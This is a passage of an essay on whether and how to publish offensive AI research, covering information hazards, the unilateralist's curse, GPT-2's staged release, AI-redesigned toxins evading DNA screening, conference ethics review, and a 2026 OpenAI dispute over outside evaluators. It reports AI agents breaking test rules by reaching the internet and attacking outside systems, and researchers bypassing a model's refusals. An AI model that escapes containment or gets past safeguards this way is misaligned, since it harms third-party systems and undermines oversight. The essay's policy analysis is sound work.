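Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs to cause harm. Even the news that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially effective idea that is already public, sparing attackers a search through many possibilities.

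An agent's code is mainly a data hazard, which redaction can address, but a redacted paper still spreads the idea. Publicity can add an attention hazard by drawing notice to that idea, so a press release deserves the same scrutiny as the paper.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. A team that announces a discovery but calls it too dangerous to describe has already released the idea and made people more interested in it.

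Bostrom's paper catalogues possible harms and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a result an information hazard is not an argument for withholding it.

### Two arguments about publication

The security case for openness depends on three premises:

1. Attackers who could use the work already have the knowledge or will soon get it.
2. Many defenders lack the knowledge and would act on it.
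3. An effective defence exists, and defenders can put it in place at a reasonable cost.

If all three conditions hold, publication helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe think the conditions often hold for an ordinary software flaw, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Flaws are in steady supply, so attackers may well find the same one. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates.

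Each premise can fail elsewhere. A government's hackers may be able to reproduce a result on their own, but Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The second premise is weak where the main defenders are large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and may already know what the paper contains.

The third premise did not hold for a weakness in mechanical locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. The weakness let someone with one ordinary key to a building work out the master key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

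Shevlane and Dafoe expect attacks that use AI to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because many exploit ordinary social life. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones.

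The case for withholding has four premises:

1. Some attackers could use the work but could not produce it.
2. Withholding it would keep it from them for a useful time.
3. Defenders would lose little without it.
4. Researchers can later release what they withhold now, but cannot take back what they have published.

The fourth premise is the most secure, though waiting does harm if defenders are exposed in the meantime. The second depends on how hard the work is to reproduce. The third is often the most doubtful, because defenders may need the attack itself to build a way of detecting it. But a public detector can help attackers too. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, found that if they discarded every article their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

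Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing in 2020, mainly about fake text and speech. Their argument fits an agent that deceives people well, but an agent that breaks into computers falls between the AI cases and computer security. It attacks software, which owners can patch, but it can then move on to another weakness.

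The case for withholding such an agent's code is much stronger than the case for withholding its test results. A hospital can use the finding that separating networks stopped the agent, but few hospitals have staff who could use the agent itself. The results are also less useful to an attacker than a working tool.

Neither argument covers the wider benefits of publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of science. These benefits might make a paper worth publishing even if it slightly increases misuse.

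### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten teams have independently built similar agents, and releasing even one would do more harm than good. Each team wants to do the right thing but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one team releases its agent is about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model how harmful release becomes more likely as more teams are able to release the same work. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Each team's estimate of the value of release equals the true value plus a random error. No team is selfish or biased towards release, but the team with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the work is released. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero,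 a single team has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging release to be beneficial. With four teams, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

They propose that people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. Teams could share their reasoning, although sharing the details of a dangerous result may itself spread it. A team that cannot consult the others can imagine that it is the most optimistic of them and ask whether it would still publish. In one version of the model, a lone team should act whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two teams and to 1 with four.

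Teams can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. If release in the first example required six of the ten teams to agree, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. Scientists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

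The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. Suppose release would do good, but any one of ten reviewers can block it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience saw a similar effect while helping to prepare a study of AI-designed proteins. According to the National Academies, he said the least risk-tolerant reviewers can have outsized influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied. A majority vote is less vulnerable to one unusually bold or cautious judgement.

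The 65% figure assumes that the teams' errors are independent, but teams in one field read the same papers and share many assumptions. If the teams always erred together, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%, however many teams there were. The real figure probably lies between 10% and 65%. A vote cannot correct a mistake that every team makes, which is a reason to include people from outside the field.

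Another objection is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues admit this, and also that their principle might have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* slightly overstates this as a concession that the historical record does not support them. Bostrom and colleagues call the record unclear and suggest that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than the failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include people outside the group able to act, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg.

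The full disclosure tradition in computer security depends on people who publish flaws that vendors would rather hide. If vendors voted on whether to publish, they would often choose silence for the wrong reasons. But a researcher can expose a company's negligence without releasing a tool for exploiting it, so the history of whistleblowing supports publishing a warning more than it supports publishing an offensive AI agent.

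### Will others find it anyway?

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon have found the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a good reason to think that publication adds less harm if attackers would have discovered it themselves, but not if other researchers would have published it. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

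Their rule prevents a circular excuse for publishing. If ten teams each publish because they expect the others to, their prediction comes true only because they all acted on it. Under the rule, the baseline for estimating marginal harm should include what criminals would have worked out for themselves, but not what other scientists might have chosen to release.

The rule is sometimes too strict as advice to a single team. If another laboratory will publish the same agent next month regardless, withholding it will protect people for a month at most. But researchers who make this argument should be able to say who is about to publish and what. They could also contact the other laboratory, since two teams that each expect the other to publish might both prefer to wait. Even if others soon have the same idea, they may not release equally good code.

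### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. It released the smallest version first and larger ones over the following months, because it feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI made this decision itself and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version of GPT-2. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, they wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also criticised the length of the delay, since researchers often withhold details of software flaws for only about a month. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

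The students showed that people outside a leading laboratory could reproduce the model. Graduate students who can train a language model are in or above the Goldilocks zone, so their success did not show that a typical fraudster could do the same. But they then published their copy, which gave the model to people who lacked those skills. OpenAI could keep the model from the public only as long as everyone else able to copy it also withheld it, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

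The comparison with software flaws was also weak because a vendor uses a delay to write a patch, whereas OpenAI's delay would not lead to a fix for people's tendency to believe what they read. The delay could still give researchers time to study misuse, but that goal is less definite, so it is harder to say when the delay should end.

### AI-designed proteins in 2025

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to catch dangerous requests. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

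The team first warned a few trusted contacts and worked confidentially with DNA companies on a fix. Around July 2024, it told companies worldwide about the weakness and the updated software. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, the first author, recalled that the main screening systems had a patch within two weeks of the discovery. Deciding what to publish took a year and a half to nearly two years.

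According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some urged full transparency and others restraint. The manuscript's reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that *Science* rejected the first submission as too vague to reproduce.

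The researchers and the journal settled on managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what that person could already get. This let the team include much more information in the *Science* paper than in a version posted in December 2024. It divided the rest into three levels: the redesigned sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the code.

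Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people from a recognisable institution who have a reason for asking should get access. Refused applicants receive the reasons and can reply. The scheme also provides for releasing material when the risk declines, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can no longer run it. The project gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running.

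This is the most useful precedent for a university team, because it deals with dangerous material that accompanies a paper. IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, because Alexanian also co-wrote it. That could matter if a critic asked for the data to challenge the findings. The accounts from Microsoft Research date from about the time the scheme opened, so they cannot show how well it works.

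The idea has since spread a little. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium that has written data-sharing agreements for such findings and is setting up a standing group to coordinate the response. A second study, of toxins that someone might order in separate pieces, had already needed similar treatment.

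The protein study also had the advantage, which a team with an offensive agent would lack, that a fairly small number of companies could install a fix before the public heard about the problem. But Alexanian expects the fix to become less effective as AI tools design proteins that are less like natural ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company also chose who got access. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the first partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own products. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds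 necessary to me* (2026), the independent developer Simon Willison found this persuasive and supported giving the industry time to prepare.

By June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But a head start helps only if someone repairs what the partners find, and repairs have lagged far behind Anthropic's own reports of flaws in open-source software. The head start was also short. Happe and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has comparable capabilities, in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. How much that helped attackers depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

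Anthropic soon released a version for everyone, Claude Fable 5. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported on 10 June that it came with safeguards. Within days, the US government issued an order citing national security. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that Anthropic had suspended both models to comply.

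The order affected defenders unequally. Some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*).

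Anthropic could switch the models off because they ran on computers it controlled, but OpenAI could not have done the same with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. This is a good argument for hosting an offensive agent instead of handing out copies. However, the episode also showed that defenders who rely on a hosted tool can lose it overnight through a decision in which they have no say. A university that offered managed access to an agent would have to tell foreign applicants about this risk.

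### The clash with open-science rules

Scientists share code and data so that others can check their results, and security conferences increasingly require it. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, which summarises the rules for the 2026 conference, requires authors to share their artifacts (the materials behind a paper, such as code, data and finished programs) "publicly and permanently". Authors who do not share them face immediate rejection, even if the conference has already accepted the paper. The summary mentions no exception for dangerous artifacts, though the conference may have made exceptions in practice.

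If applied literally, a rule that papers must release their code leaves a team with an offensive agent only bad options: release the agent, leave it out of the study, or publish somewhere with lower standards of evidence. The rule also favors careless teams over careful ones, because a team that withholds its code loses its paper.

The rules for 2027 are more flexible. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) still expects authors to publish their artifacts once the conference accepts the paper, but allows exceptions for reasons such as "adversarial risk", licences and harm to the people studied. Every paper needs an appendix explaining how to get the artifacts or why the authors cannot provide them. Where possible, authors should still submit the withheld material to the reviewers, who must keep it confidential.

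This is a sensible compromise because confidential review lets a few experts check a withheld agent for problems that outsiders cannot detect, such as copying a published attack. It also discourages researchers from calling their code dangerous when it is only untidy. Many of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit did not mention release, and the new rules would require their authors to explain their decision.

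The call does not define adversarial risk or say how much of it justifies withholding. Authors could give a better reason than "too dangerous" by assessing each artifact separately, as the protein researchers did. The test network might be safe to publish, the agent's activity logs might need editing, and the agent itself might be available only to vetted people. The appendix could say who decides on applications for access and when the team will reconsider.

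Confidential submission creates its own security problem. To keep authors anonymous, the conference asks them to share artifacts through anonymous links that do not track visitors. Anyone who obtained such a link could download a working offensive agent without the authors knowing. It would be safer if the conference hosted the agent and let reviewers run it there, or if reviewers first examined records of its runs and asked for the code only if they needed it.

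After publication, other scientists depend on managed access to check the work. Vetted scientists could rerun the agent, but they would also need somewhere to report their results, and USENIX Security has stopped accepting papers submitted as replications for 2027.

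## Review by conferences and by AI companies

Because university boards seldom review offensive AI projects, a team's first outside reviewers are often the conference reviewers who read its finished paper. Computer security researchers publish much of their most important work at a few annual conferences, so their rules influence the whole field. AI companies can publish on their own websites instead, and they depend more on internal review and on the outside evaluators they invite.

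### How a conference ethics committee works

A conference ethics committee examines finished papers with ethical problems during peer review. Committee chairs described the usual procedure to Hantke and colleagues. A reviewer who notices a possible problem flags the paper in the review form. One or two committee members then read it and question the authors through the conference's submission system. The committee makes a recommendation, but it has no formal power to reject a paper. The programme chairs decide, and sometimes publish a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics, as happened with the censorship study Encore.

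Suppose the team that attacked twenty borrowed servers submits its paper, and a reviewer flags the agent's connection to an outside company's model. A committee member might ask whether the agent could have reached other systems through that connection, and whether the team told the company how it got past the model's refusals. The team can still report the bypass before publication if it hasn't already, but it can't undo a break-in to somebody else's computer. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees made a similar distinction between missing disclosure, which authors can often correct during review, and mistreatment of participants, which they cannot.

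The procedure works only if a reviewer flags the paper. Some interviewees worried that reviewers who concentrate on technical questions would overlook ethical ones, and one suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Reviewers are unlikely to overlook a paper about an AI attacker, but they could easily miss a detail such as a test that ran over the public internet.

### From one sentence to a committee

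USENIX Security was the first of the four leading security conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, with a single sentence in 2013. The others are IEEE S&P, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS).

Sources differ on when the first committees began. Hantke and colleagues say they began in 2022, at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. Sri Ramulu and colleagues date the IEEE committee to 2022 in one footnote and 2023 in another. The dates may differ because a conference usually issues its call for papers the year before it meets.

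The first USENIX committee was semi-formal. The chairs asked 15 experienced reviewers from different fields to deal with whatever problems came up. By 2025 it included philosophers, each working with a technical member, according to two of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed. Nine of the interviewees mentioned the Minnesota study of Linux as a reason for the new attention to ethics, though one called it only a catalyst. Another reason was the growth in submissions, which have more than doubled since 2020. Programme committees used to meet in a single room and discuss every paper.

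The four conferences still had different arrangements for 2026:

| Conference | Ethics first in the call | Who examines flagged papers | Ethics section in 2026 | 2024 papers with ethics-related terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee | Required in every paper | 28.3% |
| NDSS | 2015 | Ethics committee | Not required in every paper | 20.7% |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | Ethics committee | Not required in every paper | 23.0% |
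| CCS | 2017 | Track chairs, each within their own field | Not required in every paper | 16.5% |

For 2026, CCS did not strictly require approval from a university ethics board, but it asked authors to reason about ethics beyond what a board would demand. A CCS track chair probably knows more about a paper's technique than a central committee does, but may also be more used to the field's usual practices.

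### The USENIX experiment

USENIX Security made an ethics section mandatory in 2025, which caught many authors off guard. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because of missing sections. This rate presumably covers only papers rejected before full review, since leading conferences ultimately reject far more than a fifth of submissions. It therefore reflects how many authors missed the new requirement and is weak evidence of how many did unethical research.

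USENIX made its rules stricter for 2026. It required an appendix of up to one page with the exact title "Ethical Considerations", and warned that the chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors had to identify everyone the research or its publication might affect, describe the possible harms, say which ones they had reduced and which remained, and explain separately why they went ahead with the research and why they decided to publish. They could use another method of analysis if they justified it. They also had to attest that they believed both the research and their plans after publication were ethical.

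Several of the guidelines apply directly to offensive AI. Authors must justify breaking a service's terms of use, which many guardrail bypasses do. Approval from a university board is not enough, because USENIX does not expect boards to understand security research well. Authors also can't justify a procedure just by saying that an earlier paper used it, since what was acceptable then may no longer be. This matters for offensive AI because the models have improved so much since the earliest papers.

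The guidelines were less helpful on the central question of whether to build an attacker at all. None of the examples USENIX gave in 2025 concerns an autonomous agent. The closest is about software analysis that finds flaws faster and so helps both defenders and attackers. USENIX advises researchers to think broadly about both effects, including when choosing a project. It also says the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once complete, but it doesn't say how a team would recognise such a case.

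For 2027, USENIX dropped the requirement and instead "strongly encouraged" an ethics appendix. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask its authors for more information. USENIX gave no reason in the call, but the mandatory sections had been unpopular. One programme chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". USENIX expects most papers to use "established research approaches" and need little ethical analysis, so that authors and reviewers can concentrate on work with new or substantial risks.

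That is a reasonable way to treat a paper about a mathematical proof, but for offensive AI, much depends on who decides what is established. Researchers have published dozens of papers on agents for penetration testing, so a team could honestly regard another one as routine, even if a newer model makes its agent far more dangerous than earlier ones. It would be safer for USENIX to require an ethics appendix for every autonomous attack tool.

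Oddly, the 2027 rules require a team to explain why it withholds an agent's code, but not why it built the agent. USENIX's full call for 2026 required both explanations. It also let authors withhold code that attackers might use before defences were in place, although the conference's short policy summary didn't mention this.

### What two studies found

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, before any of them required an ethics section. Of these, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, 270 had a section on it, and 45 discussed it elsewhere. The 839 include many theoretical papers and system designs, so the lack of discussion does not necessarily mean neglect.

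Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with about 21% of the other 1,038. Most papers on offensive agents would belong to the second group. Discussions of ethics often covered disclosure. In all, 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, 159 discussed reducing risks or weighing them against benefits, and 18 discussed fairness.

Three researchers coded the first 460 papers together or in parallel. One person coded each remaining paper, with a spot check of 10% of the total. Hantke and colleagues provide a partial check on the result. Their computer search of the four conferences' papers found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of those from 2024, which is fairly close to the 27% in which Sri Ramulu and colleagues found some discussion of ethics, given how different the methods were.

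Both teams also interviewed researchers. Sri Ramulu and colleagues spoke to 24 and found that many relied on instinct, experience and what their supervisors had taught them. Most had no formal training in ethics. One objected to colleagues who insisted that ethics was clear-cut, yet considered it unethical to attack an American company's firewall and ethical to breach China's national one. Researchers who test an offensive agent against foreign systems might therefore get different verdicts from different reviewers.

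Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from conference chairs and 37 review forms, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. The interviewees rated possible reforms from 1 to 5. Bringing outside ethics experts onto committees and writing guidance for particular research methods each averaged 4.6. A single committee for all four conferences averaged 4.0, and a badge for papers with especially thorough ethical analysis averaged only 2.45. Interviewees were told to ignore practical obstacles, so the scores measure how much they would like each reform and not whether they would be willing to staff it.

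People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also recruited through their own professional contacts, and got no replies from the researchers they approached in places such as India, Hong Kong and Russia. The two studies are good evidence of what researchers write and what some of them think, but neither measured whether ethics committees have prevented any harm.

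### Review after the work is done

Conferences review a paper only after the agent has been built and the experiments are over. One person interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues called the lack of earlier review "pretty fundamentally broken". The criticism is right about harm from the experiments themselves. If an agent attacks an outside system during a test, as happened in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026, a conference's ethics committee can only decide what to do with the paper afterwards.

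A conference committee reviews a paper after the research is done, but it can still reduce harm from publication if the team has not released its agent. The committee can persuade the team to withhold the code, warn the people who need to prepare, or remove details that would mostly help attackers. Late review is therefore more useful for an offensive prototype than for a study that has already deceived its participants.

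Conference rules may also affect what researchers attempt. Several of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees had abandoned ideas on ethical grounds, including one who had wanted to replicate sophisticated attacks on live systems. But they didn't say that fear of rejection was the reason. The effect is also hard to measure, because abandoned projects don't produce papers that can be counted.

Pre-registration, in which researchers file their plan before they start, is a more direct response. It is established in medicine and the social sciences. Hantke and colleagues proposed it for security research in 2024, and the Federated Review Boards that Dirksen and colleagues suggested the same year would put it into practice.

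For the server team, a pre-registered plan might name the research question, the machines the agent may attack, the model it will use, the barriers around the test and the events that would stop the test. Before the first run, a reviewer could object to an open internet connection. Later, the conference committee could compare the paper with the plan and ask about any differences. The team could commit to limits and stopping rules even though it could not predict the agent's individual actions. It could report a change of model as an amendment.

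In medicine, many of these registers are public. A public plan for an AI attack could give criminals the idea a year before defenders had results to use, so a register for this work would have to keep plans sealed, at least until publication. It would also need a reviewer with authority to object, because a register alone would only record a bad plan and its date.

Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that authors could once ask an ethics question before submitting a paper, but that the organisers ended the service because few people used it. One explanation was that the authors who most need an ethics committee have not noticed a problem. Three junior interviewees wanted such a service, while at least four senior ones thought committees lacked the time to run it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found support for a body that would advise the whole field from the design stage onwards,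 but no clear idea of who would start, staff or pay for it.

A conference could begin by advising only the teams that plan the most dangerous projects, such as self-spreading or fully autonomous attack software. Advising every author would overwhelm a committee of volunteers, but advising these teams might take only a few meetings a year.

### Text instead of safeguards

Reviewers see only the write-up, which can make a badly run experiment look sound. One reviewer told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that reviewers cannot determine whether authors did their research ethically, only whether they addressed the issues in the write-up. Mandatory ethics sections can make this worse. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied phrases from other papers or used language models to write theirs. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to complicated password rules, which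 lead people to reuse passwords.

The sections still have some value. More than half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that writing the sections helped them reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX in 2025 than for any other conference. A written claim also gives a committee something specific to question. For example, if a team writes that its agent could not reach the internet, a reviewer can ask how the team knows.

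Several interviewees wanted a checklist like the one used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with standard questions and space for authors to explain their answers. A checklist is harder to answer with general statements about responsible research, and it can remind authors of a danger they had not considered. This could help with offensive AI, where authors may come from machine learning and know little about the customs of security research. But a checklist mainly helps authors who forget, because those who don't care can tick a box with even less effort than copying a paragraph.

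Hantke and colleagues recommend a compromise. Every author would answer four questions from the USENIX guidelines, on stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that the paper needs no further discussion. USENIX instead made the whole appendix optional for 2027. The four questions seem the better choice because, as one interviewee pointed out, some of the worst ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to their work.

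A committee has to ask for evidence if it wants to reward safeguards as well as what a paper says about them. Two senior interviewees suggested that authors submit their university board's documents with the paper. The same approach would work for containment. The server team could submit its network records, the results of a test of its barriers, the date on which it reported the bypass, and a list of incidents during the experiments. Someone determined to lie could still falsify these, but a careless team could not produce them at the last minute. The audit of 54 papers on offensive agents suggests that such evidence is needed, because far more papers recognised the danger of misuse than reported doing anything specific about it.

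Under USENIX's 2025 guidelines, it is unethical to foresee that an activity might do harm, do it anyway, and then document how others could avoid the harm in future. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly all offensive research, since almost any attack tool might do harm. USENIX presumably meant harm that the researchers could have avoided, because in its 2026 guidelines it expects authors to list the risks that remain.

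### Preprints and other conferences

A conference that rejects a paper can't keep it from the public. USENIX explicitly lets authors post a preprint during review. Journalists covered the Toronto worm before any conference or journal had announced a decision on the paper. Preprints also weaken the practice of publishing a disputed paper with a warning on its first page, because people may read a preprint without the warning.

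Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees dismissed the worry that rejected authors would publish elsewhere. They said a paper outside the leading conferences has "basically no impact" and does little for a researcher's career. The prospect of obscurity may well deter a doctoral student who needs publications, but it does not protect potential victims of crime, because a criminal who wants a working agent has no reason to care where its makers described it.

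Conferences elsewhere in the field also reject papers inconsistently. One interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Half of the interviewees complained that even a single conference changes its guidelines from year to year. Hantke and colleagues therefore want the conferences to share their standards. Many interviewees liked the idea of a single committee for all the conferences but doubted that it could work, because the conferences have separate managements and tight schedules. A more realistic plan is a joint body that writes common rules and leaves individual cases to each conference. As a first step, Hantke and colleagues have opened an online wiki that collects existing policies and lets people discuss new ones.

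Shared standards would stop authors from seeking out the most lenient conference. Smaller conferences might copy them, as one junior interviewee hoped. The standards would still not apply to preprints or to researchers who never submit to a conference.

Conferences could reduce this gap with a narrower rule. Authors could still post a paper about an offensive agent, since it may carry an urgent warning, but would agree not to release the agent itself until the ethics committee had considered it. A conference could enforce this by rejecting papers whose authors broke the agreement. The delay would do little harm to defenders, who can seldom use the code in the first months, and it would let the committee act before a release that can't be undone.

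Reviewers disagree about whether to publish valuable results from an unethical study. Some of Sri Ramulu and colleagues' interviewees wanted to reject such papers immediately, while others thought that the harm was already done and the field could learn from the mistake. They agreed more readily about papers whose publication would itself cause harm. With an offensive agent, harm from publication is often the more serious problem, and a note of disapproval on the paper's first page would not prevent it.

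### Review inside AI companies

An AI company can review dangerous research much earlier than a conference can. The company decides which experiments to run, can stop them at any time, and controls access to the model. But its reviewers are less independent. USENIX bars people from reviewing a paper if they share an employer with an author, a rule that would disqualify every company employee on an internal safety committee.

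Early access is useful only if someone acts on what they learn from it. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw agents break the rules by reaching the internet, but testing continued.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that set out how they intend to manage the risks of their most capable models. But these are limited evidence of what happens when an employee or an outsider disagrees with the company. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is better evidence, although much of it remains secret.

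After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like employees have. About three weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

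#### The two accounts

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

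The three researchers give separate explanations for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

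In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. They say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that Wang reported opening the email to the executive within minutes. They also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest model might be to monitor.

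Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three people it dismissed have their reputations to defend. The accounts may also overlap more than either side admits. If the rules were changing during the investigation, Korbak could have shared something his managers considered off limits while acting in good faith. Only Korbak reports that communication with METR was the stated reason for his dismissal, so the three dismissals should not all be described as punishment for talking to an evaluator. OpenAI's denial does not settle the matter either, since the company has declined to say what the violations were.

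#### What the dispute means for outside review

OpenAI has a legitimate safety interest in controlling what its staff share. Records of a model's attack could contain unrepaired security flaws, stolen passwords or the victim's private data. An employee who passed these on carelessly, even to a trustworthy evaluator, would make a leak more likely.

But an outside evaluator mostly sees what the company lets it see. METR could not send its own staff into OpenAI's systems without permission, and it needed insiders to explain what the records meant. If those insiders believe they could be fired for saying too much, they will share less, and the evaluator may not know what it has missed. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have already made former colleagues afraid to speak. They offer no measurement of this and have an interest in saying it, but the fear would be understandable whatever the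 true reasons for the dismissals were.

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. To meet the second request, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing, before an investigation begins, on which records the evaluator may see, which employees may speak to it, what those employees must remove before sharing material, and what the evaluator may publish. An employee who followed the agreement would have a defence, and the company could point to a specific clause if someone broke it.

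It is less clear who could overrule OpenAI's management in such a dispute. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies hold "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". None of them has publicly reversed the dismissals or said whether it reviewed them. An author who thinks a conference's decision is unfair can submit the paper to another conference, but an employee who objects to a company's decision about a dangerous experiment may have nowhere else to take the objection, because the evidence belongs to the company.

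A company could give outside reviewers more influence without letting them run its business. For example, it could require an outside evaluator's agreement before restarting a test that had let an agent escape, and let the evaluator disclose a refusal publicly. The company would keep its secrets, but its own staff's advice would no longer be enough to restart such a test.
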